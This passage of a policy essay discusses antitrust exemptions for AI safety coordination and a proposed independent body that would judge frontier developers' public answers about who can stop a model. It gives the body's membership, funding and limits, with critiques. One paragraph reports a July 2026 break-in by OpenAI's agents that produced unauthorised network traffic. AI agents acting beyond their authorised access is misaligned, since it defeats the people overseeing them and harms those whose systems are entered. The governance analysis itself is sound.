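Congress could also write an antitrust exemption for AI safety. In the securities industry, courts have sometimes set antitrust law aside where the SEC actively supervises the conduct. But an official title does not guarantee an exemption. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to exempt North Carolina's dental board because the state had not actively supervised it. Practising dentists controlled the board, which had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth.

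Antitrust and constitutional law therefore both favour a body with an active public supervisor. But an American antitrust exemption would not protect developers in the European Union, which has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition.

### A body that can only embarrass

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking each frontier developer to answer three questions in public, as a first step that needs no new law. The first is who inside the company can stop a model, and who answers for letting it go ahead. The second is who outside the company checks that decision, and what they can do if they disagree. The third is what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it.

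An acceptable answer would include a name, a date and a number, such as how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. It would also describe a time when someone used or tested the power to stop a model, or admit that nobody ever had. The requirement about stopping a model is the most useful, because a company can easily describe an emergency procedure that has never worked.

Each developer would also publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. A widening gap between the two times would show that checking was falling behind, though neither measures safety, since a long review can be a bad one. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents illustrates the danger of falling behind. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

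A small independent body would judge the answers. Rosenbacke and colleagues set out its design in a term sheet:

| Feature | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Members | Five to seven, including people from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI |
| Excluded | Any developer or investment fund that the body judges |
| Terms | Three years; only a majority of the other members can remove someone |
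| Money | A pooled levy on developers and investors, with no contributor above 20% and two years' funding committed in advance |
| Publication | Every answer, the body's judgement and reasons, and the company's unedited reply |
| Timetable | First judgements within eight weeks of the deadline, then updates every six months |
| Closure | The body dissolves if no developer or fund has taken part after two years |

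The body could only announce that a company had failed to give a proper answer. It could not inspect a model, certify it as safe, write a technical standard or stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that this is a start and would later add contracts letting a supervisor inside each developer halt large training runs, releases or the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment. These stops would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed. They ultimately want a law, because a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from a contract or move the work abroad.

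Even a supervisor with legal powers may be too timid to use them. The paper cites Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. The paper's proposed supervisor would therefore have to record its decisions not to act, so that others could review them.

The evidence on Responsible Care gives some reason to doubt the first step. Chief executives signed those self-assessments too, and signing did not make their companies cleaner. Unlike Responsible Care, the new proposal would have outsiders judge the answers and publish the results. Whether that is enough depends on how much customers, insurers and investors care. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope hospitals will refuse to buy from companies that do not answer, but say that if buyers and investors don't act,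 the first developer to answer will bear the cost and gain nothing.

They ask governments for the same openness, and argue that secrecy should cover the contents of a decision record but never its existence. A safety body could apply this rule to its own minutes by publishing each director's vote and reasons, removing any details that would help an attacker, and saying that it had removed them. Directors might speak less freely, but outsiders could see who had opposed a strict test.

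The term sheet does not say who would choose the first members, although the members would then control removals. Unless a law required it, the levy would be a donation, and a 20% cap on each contributor's share means the body would need at least five contributors. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they could benefit if the idea were widely adopted.

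Nobody could overrule the new body either. It would publish its own mistakes and companies' replies, but Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that "there is no last checker, only the next one". The closure rule is a weak substitute because it depends on whether anybody takes part, and a body that accepted vague answers would probably attract developers more easily than one that rejected them.
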